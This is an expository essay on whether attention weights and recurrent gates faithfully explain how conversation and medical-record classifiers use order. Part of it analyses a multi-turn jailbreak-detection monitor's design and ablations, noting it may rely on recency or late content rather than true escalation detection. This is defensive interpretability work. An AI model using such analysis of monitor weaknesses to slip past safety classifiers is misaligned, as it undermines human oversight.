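# Attention weights and recurrent gates as explanations of sequence classifiers: what they show about the use of temporal order

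## Sequence classifiers and what it means to rely on order

A sequence classifier reads an ordered series of items and returns one label for the whole series. Each item, called a turn here, is usually one message in a conversation, but it can also be one visit in a medical record or one frame of a video. Many of these models compute attention weights, which set how much each turn counts in a weighted average, or gates, which control how much a recurrent network (one that reads the turns one after another) keeps of what it has read. These numbers look informative, and developers often present them as explanations of the label. Developers also shuffle the turns, see the label change, and conclude that the model uses the order of the turns. The strength of these inferences depends on what "uses the order" means, and the phrase covers at least four different claims.

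Such models are used in dialogue research to identify emotions and intents. *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding* (Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) compared recurrent models that do this, though they label each turn separately rather than the conversation as a whole. In medicine, sequence classifiers estimate risk from patient records. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) predicted heart failure from a dataset of 263,683 patients and about 14 million visits. In AI safety, they monitor whole conversations, because checking a single prompt or image can miss harmful intent that runs across a longer narrative, as *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) reports for image generators. The monitor in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) similarly has to infer the user's intent from the conversation alone.

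### From turns to a label

The usual pipeline has three stages. An encoder converts each turn into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A middle layer, recurrent or attention-based, combines the vectors of all the turns into a single vector. A final layer uses that vector to compute a score for every possible label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety monitor built this way at the security company Zscaler. It looks for jailbreaks, conversations in which a user tries to talk a language model out of its safety rules. A pretrained language encoder converts each turn separately into 768 numbers. The model adds a learned vector for the turn's position in the conversation and another for the speaker. Four attention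 layers then combine information across the turns, including individual words from any turn. A linear layer converts the result into two scores, one for "safe" and one for "jailbreak", and the monitor raises an alarm when the jailbreak probability reaches 0.5.

Order can enter a classifier at different points. In the Zscaler model, it enters mainly through the position vectors. It also affects how the input is trimmed, because the model keeps only the latest 24 turns and, in use, leaves out the assistant's final turn. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) analyses a recurrent network that computes each hidden state from the current item and the previous hidden state, so order is already present in the vectors when the attention layer averages them. The network reads in both directions, so every hidden state reflects the entire input. A large weight on the third item therefore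 applies to that item in its context, and is much weaker evidence about the item itself than a reader of an attention map is likely to assume. In RETAIN, the vector for each visit comes from that visit alone, and order can affect the prediction only through the weights, which are produced by two recurrent networks running backwards from the latest visit.

### A threat and an apology

A classifier might have to decide whether a three-turn conversation, made up of a neutral remark N, a threat T and an apology A, leaves hostility unresolved. In the order N, T, A, somebody makes a threat and then apologises for it, so the answer is no. In the order N, A, T, the apology is for some earlier matter and the threat stands, so the answer is yes. The correct label differs even though both conversations contain the same turns, word for word.

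Real discussions also follow this pattern. Some tense discussions end in a personal attack, but in others the participants calm down, or a remark that looked sarcastic turns out to have been sincere, as Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) point out in *Wait! There's a Way Out*. In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) compared 13 models on forecasting whether an online discussion will end in a personal attack, mainly using 19,578 conversations from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView.

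### Order invariance and order sensitivity

Here x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is a conversation of n turns, and f(x) is the model's output. A permutation π rearranges the positions 1 to n, and πx is the conversation with its turns in the new order. For example, if x is (N, T, A) and π swaps the last two positions, then πx is (N, A, T).

A model f is *order-invariant* if f(πx) = f(x) for every conversation x and every permutation π. *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) uses this definition, and *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) defines "permutation-invariant" the same way. A model is *order-sensitive* if f(πx) ≠ f(x) for at least one x and one π.

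A classifier is order-sensitive if it is not order-invariant, which is a very weak property. It is enough that reordering changes the output for one conversation in a million, and the changed output may be wrong. Sensitivity also depends on what counts as the output. If a reordering moves the probability of hostility from 0.71 to 0.64 and the threshold is 0.5, the model's score changes but its label does not. A flip rate, the share of reordered inputs whose predicted label changes, does not count such a case.

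The simplest order-invariant classifier encodes each turn separately, averages the vectors and hands the average to a final layer:

f(x) = ρ( (φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)) / n ),

where φ is the encoder and ρ the final layer. Suppose φ uses just two numbers, one for threat and one for apology, so that N becomes (0, 0), T becomes (1, 0) and A becomes (0, 1). The average for N,T,A is (1/3, 1/3). The average for N,A,T is also (1/3, 1/3), because addition gives the same sum in any order. The final layer receives identical input in the two cases and must return identical output, so it gets one of the two conversations wrong. A larger encoder does not help, and neither does more training data.

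*Deep Sets* (2017) proves conversely that, when the possible elements are countable, every permutation-invariant function of a set has the form ρ(sum of φ(x)) for some φ and ρ. The proof numbers the possible elements and encodes element number c as 4 to the power −c. If N, T and A are numbers 1, 2 and 3, their sum is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 = 21/64, and no other set of elements produces that sum. A sum can therefore preserve exactly which turns occurred, but not their order.

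The proof of invariance holds only if the model encodes each turn separately. If the model instead averages the hidden states of a recurrent network, or vectors with added position information, then φ depends on the turn's position and the proof no longer applies.

A model that ignores order can still perform well. Hu and colleagues replaced their attention layers with a plain average of the turn vectors and still classified 87.1% of 14,038 test conversations correctly, against 95.0% for the full model and 58.3% for answering "safe" every time. Recall, the share of jailbreaks caught, fell further, from 92.1% to 75.6%. That drop can't be attributed to order alone, because averaging also removes the model's ability to weight some turns above others, compare turns with each other and look up single words. A variant that kept only the word lookup reached a recall of just 78.3%, although its word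 vectors carry turn positions. Training the full model without position vectors would test the effect of order more directly, but the reported ablations vary the depth and the attention components instead.

### Four claims about order

Someone who says that a classifier uses order may mean any of the following:

1. The correct labels in the data depend on order.
2. The model's internal states encode order.
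3. The model's decisions rely on order.
4. The model computes the right relation between the turns.

Evidence for one of these is often mistaken for evidence for the next, but each of the first three can hold when the next does not.

The first claim, which is about the task, holds for the threat and the apology because two orderings of the same turns have different correct labels. The second claim fails for the averaging model, even when it is trained on this task, because the average and everything computed from it are the same for N,T,A and N,A,T. Some of the baselines that Choi and colleagues compared with RETAIN have the same limitation. They count each medical code over all of a patient's visits, so they cannot represent anything the order of the visits might reveal about heart failure.

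High accuracy does not show that more than the first claim is true of a model. Tran and colleagues took two of their strongest forecasters and fed them only the latest comment at each step. The forecast for the whole conversation was "attack" if any single comment crossed the alarm threshold. That rule is order-invariant over the comments the model sees, because reordering them does not change whether any of them crosses the threshold. Accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 67.9% for one model and from 71.0% to 68.7% for the other, on data where guessing gives 50%.

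For the second model, history makes a larger difference to accuracy when only the last forecast before the outcome is counted. The same paper reports a "recovery" score and proves that it equals the accuracy of this last forecast minus the accuracy of the any-alarm rule. The model's score is +1.8 with history and −4.7 without, so its last forecast is 72.8% accurate with history and 64.0% accurate without. That is a difference of 8.8 points, compared with 2.3 points under the any-alarm rule. This comparison still does not isolate the effect of order, because removing the earlier comments removes their content as well as their sequence.

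The second claim can hold without the third. For example, a recurrent network's final hidden state might consist of three numbers indicating whether a threat has occurred, whether an apology has occurred, and whether the last turn was an apology. The state is (1, 1, 1) for N,T,A and (1, 1, 0) for N,A,T, so anyone who inspects the third number can tell the two conversations apart. But if the final layer gives that number a weight of zero, the label doesn't depend on it.

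Trained models also encode information that their task doesn't need. A probe is a small separate classifier that tries to recover some property from a model's internal vectors. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe recovered tense from the sentence vectors of one recurrent model with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors. In a related experiment on the ordinary task, starting with random word vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy for that kind of model from 82.5% to 61.4%.

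These results concern tense, so they extend to order only by analogy. The analogy is fairly safe for recurrent networks, because they build each state from the previous one, and their states will generally carry traces of order whether or not the task requires it. The tense experiment also shows that the four claims do not each build on the one before, since the states encoded tense even though the labels did not depend on it at all.

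The third claim can hold without the fourth. Take a model that answers "unresolved" exactly when the last turn is a threat. It labels both N,T,A and N,A,T correctly, and it plainly relies on order. Across all six orderings of the three turns it goes wrong once:

| Order of the turns | Hostility unresolved? | Answer of the last-turn rule |
|---|---|---|
| N, T, A | no | no |
| T, N, A | no | no |
| T, A, N | no | no |
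| N, A, T | yes | yes |
| A, N, T | yes | yes |
| A, T, N | yes | no |

The last-turn rule gets five of the six cases right, though it never compares the threat with the apology. The averaging model must give all six the same answer, so it gets three right. The last-turn rule is an extreme form of recency weighting, in which later turns count more because of their position, whatever their relation to earlier turns. A test set with no case like A,T,N would not distinguish it from a rule that does compare the two.

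Kim and colleagues suspect a milder version of this fault in the models that forecast personal attacks. Developers train those models on each conversation as it stands just before its final comment, and Kim and colleagues argue that this biases the models toward immediate tension and away from longer dynamics. They had nine volunteers make the same forecasts on 84 conversations. Of the best model's alarms, 61% came just before a drop in estimated tension, compared with 24% of the volunteers'. By their second round, the volunteers had a false-positive rate of 15.6%, against 36.2% for the model, though they also missed more of the real attacks. This is what one would expect of a model that responds to the latest turns without detecting whether they are likely to calm the conversation, but the result is suggestive at best, because the sample is small and the tension estimates come from the model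 itself.

The fourth claim needs more evidence than a perfect score on the table. A model that checks only whether an apology comes later than the threat would label all six orderings correctly, but it would fail on a conversation in which "sorry for the late reply" follows the threat. The apology has to answer the threat, and coming later is only part of that. A claim of the fourth kind therefore has to name the relation and be supported by cases in which simpler rules give a different answer.

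### Plausible and faithful explanations

Attention weights and gate values usually appear as a heatmap, which colours each part of the input by its score. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call such an explanation *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is convincing but false. This may be worse than no explanation, because the judge will believe it describes how the model made the prediction.

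A fictional system in the same paper shows that a heatmap can be convincing and useful without being faithful. Its heatmap highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the others, and so make better decisions, even though the highlighted words played no part in any prediction. People judge a heatmap by comparing it with what they would have looked at themselves. That comparison does not involve the model, so Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. They treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered. One way to test the claim is to delete the top-ranked parts and check whether the decision changes. They expect faithfulness to be a matter of degree.

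Hu and colleagues averaged the jailbreak monitor's attention weights by turn position and divided the averages for jailbreaks by those for safe conversations. The ratio rises from 0.67 at the second turn to about 2.7 at the fourteenth. They conclude that the model has learned an implicit "escalation detector", which is a version of the fourth claim. This is plausible for conversations that gradually become more harmful, but recency weighting could produce a similar curve, and so could harmful requests that happen to come late, whatever preceded them. Conversation length might also contribute, since the paper does not explain how its averages treat conversations with fewer than fourteen turns. The paper reports no experiment that changes the weights to test whether the model's decisions change too.

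Suppose a classifier encodes N, T and A separately, without positions, and computes a weighted average with weights of 0.10 for the neutral remark and 0.45 each for the threat and the apology. Each weight stays with its turn when the turns change places, so the model computes the same average for N,T,A and N,A,T and returns the same label. The heatmap for N,T,A highlights the threat and the apology, and it may well show correctly which turns mattered. But a reader who concludes from it that the model also used their order would be wrong.

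## How attention over turns is computed and read

The last example assumed weights of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. A real classifier computes its weights from the conversation in three steps, and the inputs to those steps determine whether the order of the turns can affect the result.

### From scores to weights

Let h₁, …, hₙ be the vectors of the n turns. The model first applies a small learned function a to each vector, which gives every turn a score:

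eₜ = a(hₜ).

A score can be any real number. The softmax function then converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ)).

Finally, the model multiplies each turn's vector by its weight and adds up the results:

c = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ.

The final layer receives only c. This procedure is called attention pooling, and the formulas follow *Feed-Forward Networks with Attention Can Solve Some Long-Term Memory Problems* (Raffel and Ellis, 2015).

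Suppose the neutral remark N scores 0, the threat T scores 2 and the apology A scores 1. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. With the two-number encoding used earlier, where N is (0, 0), T is (1, 0) and A is (0, 1), the pooled vector c is (0.67, 0.24).

Softmax weights always sum to 1, so a conversation of three dull remarks still has a full unit of weight divided among them, and the only turn of a one-turn conversation always gets a weight of 1. The weights are also always positive, so they don't show whether a turn raises or lowers the score. If the final layer computes hostility by subtracting the second number in c from the first, the threat contributes +0.67 and the apology −0.24, but a heatmap of the weights shows both in the same colour, with the apology a little paler.

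### What shuffling does to the weights

Now suppose the model encodes each turn separately and without position information, so that hₜ = φ(xₜ). We shuffle the conversation and write π(t) for the original position of the turn now at position t.

1. The vector in place t is now h_π(t), because the encoder sees the same text as before. Its score is therefore e_π(t).
2. The denominator of the softmax contains the same n exponentials in a different order, so its value is the same. The weight in place t is therefore α_π(t), which means that each weight has moved with its turn.
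3. The new pooled vector is the sum of the products α_π(t)h_π(t). These are the same n products as before, and their sum doesn't depend on the order of addition. So c is unchanged, and so is the label.

For the order N, A, T, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The heatmap changes with the order of the turns, but c is still (0.67, 0.24). The proof holds for any spread of weights, so even if the threat had a weight of 0.99, the model's output would not depend on the order of the turns.

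Some researchers chose attention pooling because a weighted average ignores order. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) proposed it for classifying unordered collections, where high weights should ideally pick out the "key instances". *Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022) assesses the weights as explanations in the same setting. The weights can indicate which items mattered in such data, but they can't show how a classifier uses order, because the items have none.

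Raffel and Ellis applied the method to sequences, training it on two artificial problems, adding or multiplying numbers placed somewhere in a long series. With series of 50 to 10,000 steps, it solved 99.9% of the additions and 99.4% of the multiplications, compared with 77.4% and 55.5% for a version with equal weights. They acknowledge that addition and multiplication don't depend on order, and that the model will fail wherever order matters. If the task is to report the order of two symbols, X and Y, the model can distinguish X,X from Y,Y perfectly but can't distinguish X,Y from Y,X at all, which is the same problem as in the example of the threat and the apology.

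Many classifiers use *self-attention* to compare the turns with each other before pooling. Each turn gets a score for every turn in the conversation, and its own weighted average. These comparisons don't bring in order. The score between two turns depends only on their two vectors, so shuffling the turns rearranges the table of scores but leaves each turn with the same new vector. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves this for one layer. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the proof to any number of layers, since each layer passes the same vectors to the next in shuffled order. The model's label therefore can't depend on whether the threat or the apology came first, no matter how many layers compare them.

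### How order gets in

One way to break the symmetry is to add a position vector to each turn, so that hₜ = φ(xₜ) + pₜ. The proof then fails at its first step, because the threat has a different vector in second place than in third.

Suppose, for simplicity, that position affects only the scores, adding 0, 0.5 and 1 in the first three places. The weights become 0.05, 0.59 and 0.36 for N,T,A, and 0.04, 0.18 and 0.79 for N,A,T. Let the final layer output "unresolved" if the threat's weight exceeds the apology's by more than 0.5, and "resolved" otherwise. Both outputs are correct, and the model also gets the other four orderings of these turns right. But it does this only by giving extra weight to threats and to late turns, and adding one neutral remark can make it fail. In A,T,N,N, with the fourth place adding 1.5, the threat's weight exceeds the apology's by only 0.43, so the model outputs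 "resolved" even though no apology follows the threat.

Fixed slots have the same effect as position vectors. In *CoAStaL at SemEval-2019 Task 3*, González, Hansen and colleagues (2019) classified the emotion in the last turn of three-turn conversations. They encoded each turn separately and joined the three vectors end to end, so the final layer could treat the first turn differently from the third. A separate encoder for each slot gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.7340, and one shared encoder gave 0.7243. González and colleagues suggest that the turns may carry different weight. But both versions keep the slots, so this small difference doesn't measure what order contributes.

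The other way is to use a recurrent encoder, which computes hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁). Its state at turn t summarises every turn up to t, so a weight on turn t applies to all of those turns, not just to the text of turn t.

The three numbers in the previous section's recurrent state record whether a threat has occurred, whether an apology has occurred and whether the last turn was an apology. After N,T,A the state is (1, 1, 1). If the third turn gets a weight of 0.98, the heatmap highlights the apology and leaves the threat almost blank. But the first number in that state, which comes from the threat, still reaches the final layer at nearly full strength, so it would be wrong to conclude from the heatmap that the threat was irrelevant.

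The classifier in Ragheb, Azé and colleagues (2019), *Attention-based Modeling for Emotion Detection and Classification in Textual Conversations*, is an extreme case because the middle turn gets no attention weight but can still influence the label. Built for the same three-turn task, the classifier runs a recurrent encoder over the whole conversation in both directions, then discards the middle turn's states before the attention step. Ragheb and colleagues justify this by saying that the middle turn's effect is already implicit in the encoding of the last one. They also report that a variant using only the last turn's states scores 0.7512, close to the full model's 0.7582, and count this as evidence that the last turn is important. But those states come from an encoder that has processed all three turns, so the result is only weak evidence about the last turn's text.

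Some transformers (models built from self-attention) produce a similar effect without recurrence. They use a *causal mask*, which lets each item attend only to itself and the items before it. The threat's vector then includes information about the apology in N,A,T but not in N,T,A. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that masked attention is sensitive to order, and *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) cites that result to explain why such models can work without position vectors.

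### Heatmaps of documents and chats

*Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang et al., 2016) presents the best-known design for reading attention weights at two levels. A recurrent network processes the words of each sentence in both directions, and attention pooling combines the word states into a sentence vector. A second recurrent network and pooling step combine the sentence vectors into a document vector in the same way. At each level, the attention score measures how closely a transformed state matches a learned "context vector", which acts as a fixed query for informative words or sentences. The same design can classify conversations, with turns in place of sentences.

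Yang and colleagues note that each sentence's state also summarises the neighbouring sentences. In one of their examples, a favourable restaurant review contains the remark "I don't even like scallops", which gets little weight. They conclude that the model uses the context to identify the review as positive and so ignores the remark. That may be right, but the remark also feeds into the states of the surrounding sentences, some of which get high weights. The low weight on the remark's own state therefore doesn't establish that the model ignored its words.

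Their heatmaps also alter the weights. They colour each word according to its own weight multiplied by the square root of its sentence's weight, so that important words in unimportant sentences stay visible. If a sentence has a weight of 0.04 and a word in it has a weight of 0.5, the product of the two weights is 0.02, but the map shows 0.10. This is sensible for a picture, but it makes unimportant sentences look more important than they were.

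In *Paying Attention to Attention*, Freeman, Merriman and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of network to airline customers' chats with an automated assistant. The network ran again after every new customer turn and was used to determine whether to transfer the chat to a human agent, who would see a heatmap of the turns that had led to the transfer. Of the 7,754 conversations in the data, 1,268 were marked for transfer.

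The heatmaps were often nearly blank. Freeman and colleagues measured how even the weights were by taking the number of turns and subtracting the weights' perplexity, which is roughly the number of turns that effectively share the weight. Perfectly even weights give 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, the weights counted as even in 20% of the transferred conversations. That cut-off is rather generous, since it counts weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 as even, and Freeman and colleagues chose 0.18 for their later analysis.

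They noticed that the weights had often been more distinct a few turns earlier, and tracked three kinds of change as a conversation grew:

- The weights as a whole switch between even and uneven. They became uneven 1,589 times, 710 of them coinciding with a transfer, and became even 259 times, 22 of them coinciding with a transfer.
- A new turn sharply changes an earlier turn's score. This happened at 4,563 turns, but coincided with a transfer only 766 times.
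- A turn's score keeps changing over the rest of the conversation. This happened for 2,536 turns, with 1,098 coinciding with a transfer.

The last two counts partly reflect the cut-offs, which Freeman and colleagues set at the 75th percentile of the observed changes. They were right to use scores rather than weights, because adding a turn lowers every earlier weight even if nothing about the earlier turns has changed. In the running example, N and T alone have weights of 0.12 and 0.88, and adding A reduces them to 0.09 and 0.67. Their ratio stays the same because the turns are encoded separately, so adding A does not change their scores. If the ratio between two earlier turns changes, the new turn must have affected how the model scores them. That shows an influence of context, but the new turn's content could have the same effect in any position.

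Freeman and colleagues combined the three signals into a new heatmap for the blank cases, and human reviewers found it more informative. The reviewers' ratings measure plausibility, as defined earlier, not whether the highlighted turns caused the transfer.

### Visits and codes in RETAIN

RETAIN, the heart-failure model, removes one of these ambiguities by keeping recurrence out of the vectors that it averages. The vector vⱼ of visit j is the sum of learned vectors for the medical codes in that visit alone. One recurrent network produces a weight αⱼ for the visit. Another produces a vector βⱼ of values between −1 and 1, which rescales the individual coordinates of vⱼ. The model then computes

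c = α₁(β₁ ⊙ v₁) + … + αₙ(βₙ ⊙ vₙ),

where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate.

The final layer multiplies c by a matrix W, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability. Apart from the constant, the score before that conversion is a plain sum, so it splits exactly into one contribution for each code in each visit. The contribution of code k in visit j is

ω = αⱼ · W(βⱼ ⊙ uₖ) · xⱼₖ,

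where uₖ is the code's learned vector and xⱼₖ is 1 if the visit includes the code and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike an attention weight, ω can be negative. As Choi and colleagues point out, α alone tells a doctor which visit counted but not why.

Both recurrent networks read the visits from latest to earliest, so the weights for visit j depend on that visit and all later ones. Choi and colleagues compare this with the way doctors review a record. They also argue that if the networks ran forwards, the first visit would keep the same score however many visits followed, and recent visits could stand out only if the scores kept rising, which becomes unstable in long records. The design is therefore meant to make high weights on recent visits likely, so finding them in a heatmap is poor evidence that the model has discovered something about the patient's history.

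The formula for ω treats α and β as fixed, although both depend on the codes. In one example from the paper, adding two heart medications to a patient's record lowered the estimated risk from 0.2474 to 0.2165. The medications had negative contributions, but the positive contributions of two heart diagnoses in the last visit also shrank. So ω gives a code's share of one particular score, which generally differs from how much the score would change if the code were deleted.

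Choi and colleagues also reversed the order of this patient's visits, which originally began with skin problems and ended with heart problems. The predicted risk fell from about 25% to 9.0%, and they take this as confirmation that RETAIN can exploit sequence information. The result does show that order affects the prediction for this one patient, since a model that only counts codes would have predicted the same risk both times. But the reversal also moves every heart code from the end of the record to the beginning. A model that simply gave more weight to recent visits would also predict a lower risk, without comparing the skin problems with the heart problems.

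The results for all patients don't show whether RETAIN uses the order of visits. RETAIN reached an AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control) of 0.8705, compared with 0.8256 for a neural network given only code counts. The counts omit both the order of the visits and which codes occurred together in one visit, and the two networks also differ in design.

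### What attention leaves out in TurnGPT

The missing sign has practical consequences, as Ekstedt and Skantze (2020) found in *TurnGPT* when they analysed one model in two ways. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to predict after each word whether the speaker's turn is about to end. They then examined real changes of speaker that the model had given a probability above 0.2. For each one, they summed the attention on the words of each of the last five turns and rescaled the five sums to total 1. The current turn received about 70%. They regard the other 30% as substantial and as further evidence that the dialogue context matters.

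The second analysis used *integrated gradients*. This method gradually changes a neutral input into the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way, giving a result that can be positive or negative. Across 1,000 predictions, the current turn's contribution was mostly positive, while earlier turns tended to lower the predicted likelihood of a change of speaker. The attention figures do not show this difference, because the 30% would look the same if the earlier turns had raised the prediction. Ekstedt and Skantze hypothesize that context may reveal that a grammatically complete sentence is not yet a complete contribution.

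Even the 70% is hard to interpret because it is a sum over words, which favors long turns. If a 40-word turn follows four turns of five words each, attention spread evenly over the words gives it 40/60, or 67%. Average turn length in the datasets ranges from 7 to 28 words. Calling 70% a preference would require comparing it with each turn's share of the words. TurnGPT also uses a causal mask, so beyond the first layer the vectors of the current turn contain information from earlier turns.

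Ekstedt and Skantze got better evidence by removing the earlier turns. TurnGPT's accuracy fell as the context shrank, and fell most when no earlier turns were left. This supports the claim that earlier turns matter, but not that their order does.

### Attention against plain averaging

Replacing attention with a plain average seems to test directly what attention contributes. In the comparison described earlier, this change lowered the recall of Hu and colleagues' safety monitor by 16.5 points. Because both versions use the same turn encoder, Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to how the model combines the turns, and they name attention as the main driver of its performance.

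The averaging version lacks almost everything above the turn encoder. Besides the weighting, comparison and word lookup already mentioned, it omits the position vectors, the speaker vectors (a marker in each turn's text still identifies the speaker) and all four attention layers. In the standard design, layers of the stated size contain about 31 million parameters, whereas the linear classifier that replaces them has about 1,500. The performance gap could therefore come from weighting, order or capacity.

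Depth explains little of the gap. With one attention layer instead of four, recall is 90.33%, so the other three layers account for less than two points. Three layers do slightly worse than one, which suggests that differences of this size may be noise. Most of the gap is between having no attention layer and having one, and that first layer introduces the weights, the comparisons, the positions and about 8 million parameters all at once.

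Yang and colleagues tested weighting more cleanly by replacing their attention weights with equal weights while keeping both recurrent encoders, so the averaged vectors still carried context and order. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.6 points across six datasets. Their task was to classify reviews and questions, so the figures don't transfer directly to safety monitoring, but they do show that averaging can have little effect on accuracy when the vectors already contain information about their neighbours. Unequal weights alone are unlikely to explain the 16.5-point difference in the monitor.

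Retraining the monitor without position vectors, as suggested earlier, would be the better test of whether it uses order, and the invariance proof shows why. The monitor's attention has no causal mask, so order can affect its output only through the trimming of long conversations and through the position vectors, which the model adds to both turns and individual words. Without those vectors, the model would keep nearly all of its capacity, but its output would provably not depend on the order of the turns it receives.

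### Why later turns might get more weight

Hu and colleagues also argue from the attention weights themselves, using 500 safe conversations and 500 that belonged to the class the monitor should flag. In the safe ones, the first three turns received about 40% of the attention between turns. In the others, the attention extended further into the conversation. The contrast was larger for the lookup of individual words, where the ratio between the two classes reached about 6 at the ninth turn, 11 at the fifteenth and 16 at the twenty-first. The highest ratios fell on the user's turns. This is the pattern behind their claim that the model has learned to detect escalation, and at least four other mechanisms could produce it:

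| Reading | Why a late turn gets a large weight | What would set this reading apart |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | It is more serious than the turns before it | It gets less weight if the earlier turns are equally serious |
| Late content | The serious turn happens to come late | The same text gets as much weight in an early place |
| Recency | Late positions score higher | A harmless turn in the same place gets as much weight |
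| Turn length | It has more words, and the analysis adds up weights over words | The difference disappears when all turns have the same length |
| Accumulated state | Its vector already contains the earlier turns | The difference disappears if the turns stay separate until pooling |

Late content is a serious possibility for this monitor, because the evaluation set was deliberately built with the decisive turn late in about a fifth of the conversations that should be flagged. A model that gave the decisive turn a high weight wherever it stood would attend more to late turns in these conversations, without comparing any turns. Recency is also possible, because the model learns a separate vector for each position. In recurrent models, gates that reduce the influence of earlier turns can have the same effect. Accumulated state applies from the second attention layer onwards, because by then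 each turn's vector contains information from the others.

The averaging may also create part of the pattern. About a fifth of the conversations that should be flagged come from sources whose shortest conversation has at least nine turns, whereas every named source of safe conversations includes some with only four. For illustration, suppose that the model always spread its attention evenly, that 27% of the flagged class and 10% of the safe class reached the fourteenth turn, and that those conversations were equally long in both classes. If missing turns count as zero, the ratio at the fourteenth turn would be 2.7, the same as the peak Hu and colleagues report for attention between turns, even though this model has no preference for any turn. A breakdown by conversation length would show how much of the real ratio arises this way.

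Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, and all of them predict large weights on late turns. Telling them apart requires experiments that change the turns or the weights and record what happens to the label, because more heatmaps of the same kind won't distinguish them.

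## Tests of attention weights as explanations

In 2019, two groups independently altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and recorded the effect on the output. Their results started a dispute over whether attention explains anything. Most of the models in that dispute were small recurrent networks with a single attention layer, a standard design at the time, and the weights usually applied to the words of reviews, news articles or hospital notes. The numerical results are therefore specific to models of that period, but the same experiments can be run just as well on a classifier that reads turns.

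### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both conditions on seven binary classification datasets, four question-answering tasks and one task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network with gates) followed by attention pooling. For comparison, they trained a model that encodes each word separately.

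"Attention is not Explanation" compares attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The first is the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a slight change in the word's input, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The second is leave-one-out, which means deleting the word, running the model again and recording how far the output moves. The paper compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0.

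For the LSTM on IMDB film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, which means the two rankings agreed on just over two-thirds of the pairs, compared with half by chance. Between attention and leave-one-out, τ was about 0.3. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, all the averages were below 0.15. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention.

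Kendall's τ may be too harsh a measure of agreement. As Jain and Wallace acknowledge, most words in a long review have almost no influence, yet τ gives as much weight to the order of two irrelevant words as to the order of two decisive ones. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) used Pearson correlation instead, which depends mostly on the words with large values. With a similar LSTM on the same reviews, they found a correlation of 0.80 between attention and gradients. Attention and gradients apparently agree fairly well on which few words stand out but poorly on the rest. On questions that require two supporting facts, however, agreement was low by both measures, at 0.17 and 0.16.

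Noise from irrelevant words can't be the whole explanation either, because the model that encoded words separately was given the same irrelevant words and still reached a τ of about 0.65 on the film reviews. Jain and Wallace suspect the recurrent encoder, because its hidden states mix information from all the words.

The model that encodes each word separately is order-invariant, by the proof in the previous section. Attention therefore agreed better with the other measures in a model that cannot use order than in one that can, which weakens the case for using attention to explain the use of order.

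### Setting the weights by hand

For their second test, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's hidden states fixed and replaced its attention weights. They first shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times and took the median change in the output, which for a binary classifier is the difference in predicted probability. For one negative film review, in which the original heatmap highlighted the word "waste", the median change was 0.006. Many other texts with a large maximum weight also showed very small changes. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where shuffling changed the output a lot for patients whom the model had classified as diabetic. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few highly specific words decide those cases.

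They then searched for *adversarial* weights, which differ from the original weights as much as possible while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence near 0.69. In the film review, the adversarial weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap that highlights either one is misleading.

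The existence of adversarial weights is weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than it seems. In the running example with separately encoded turns, the weights are 0.09 for the neutral remark N, 0.67 for the threat T and 0.24 for the apology A. The final layer subtracts the apology's weight from the threat's to get a score of 0.43. Weights of 0.57, 0.43 and 0 give the same score. These new weights highlight the neutral remark, which contributes nothing to the score, but that does not mean the original weights misrepresent how the model reached 0.43. Many sets of weights can produce the same score, and their number grows with the length of the text.

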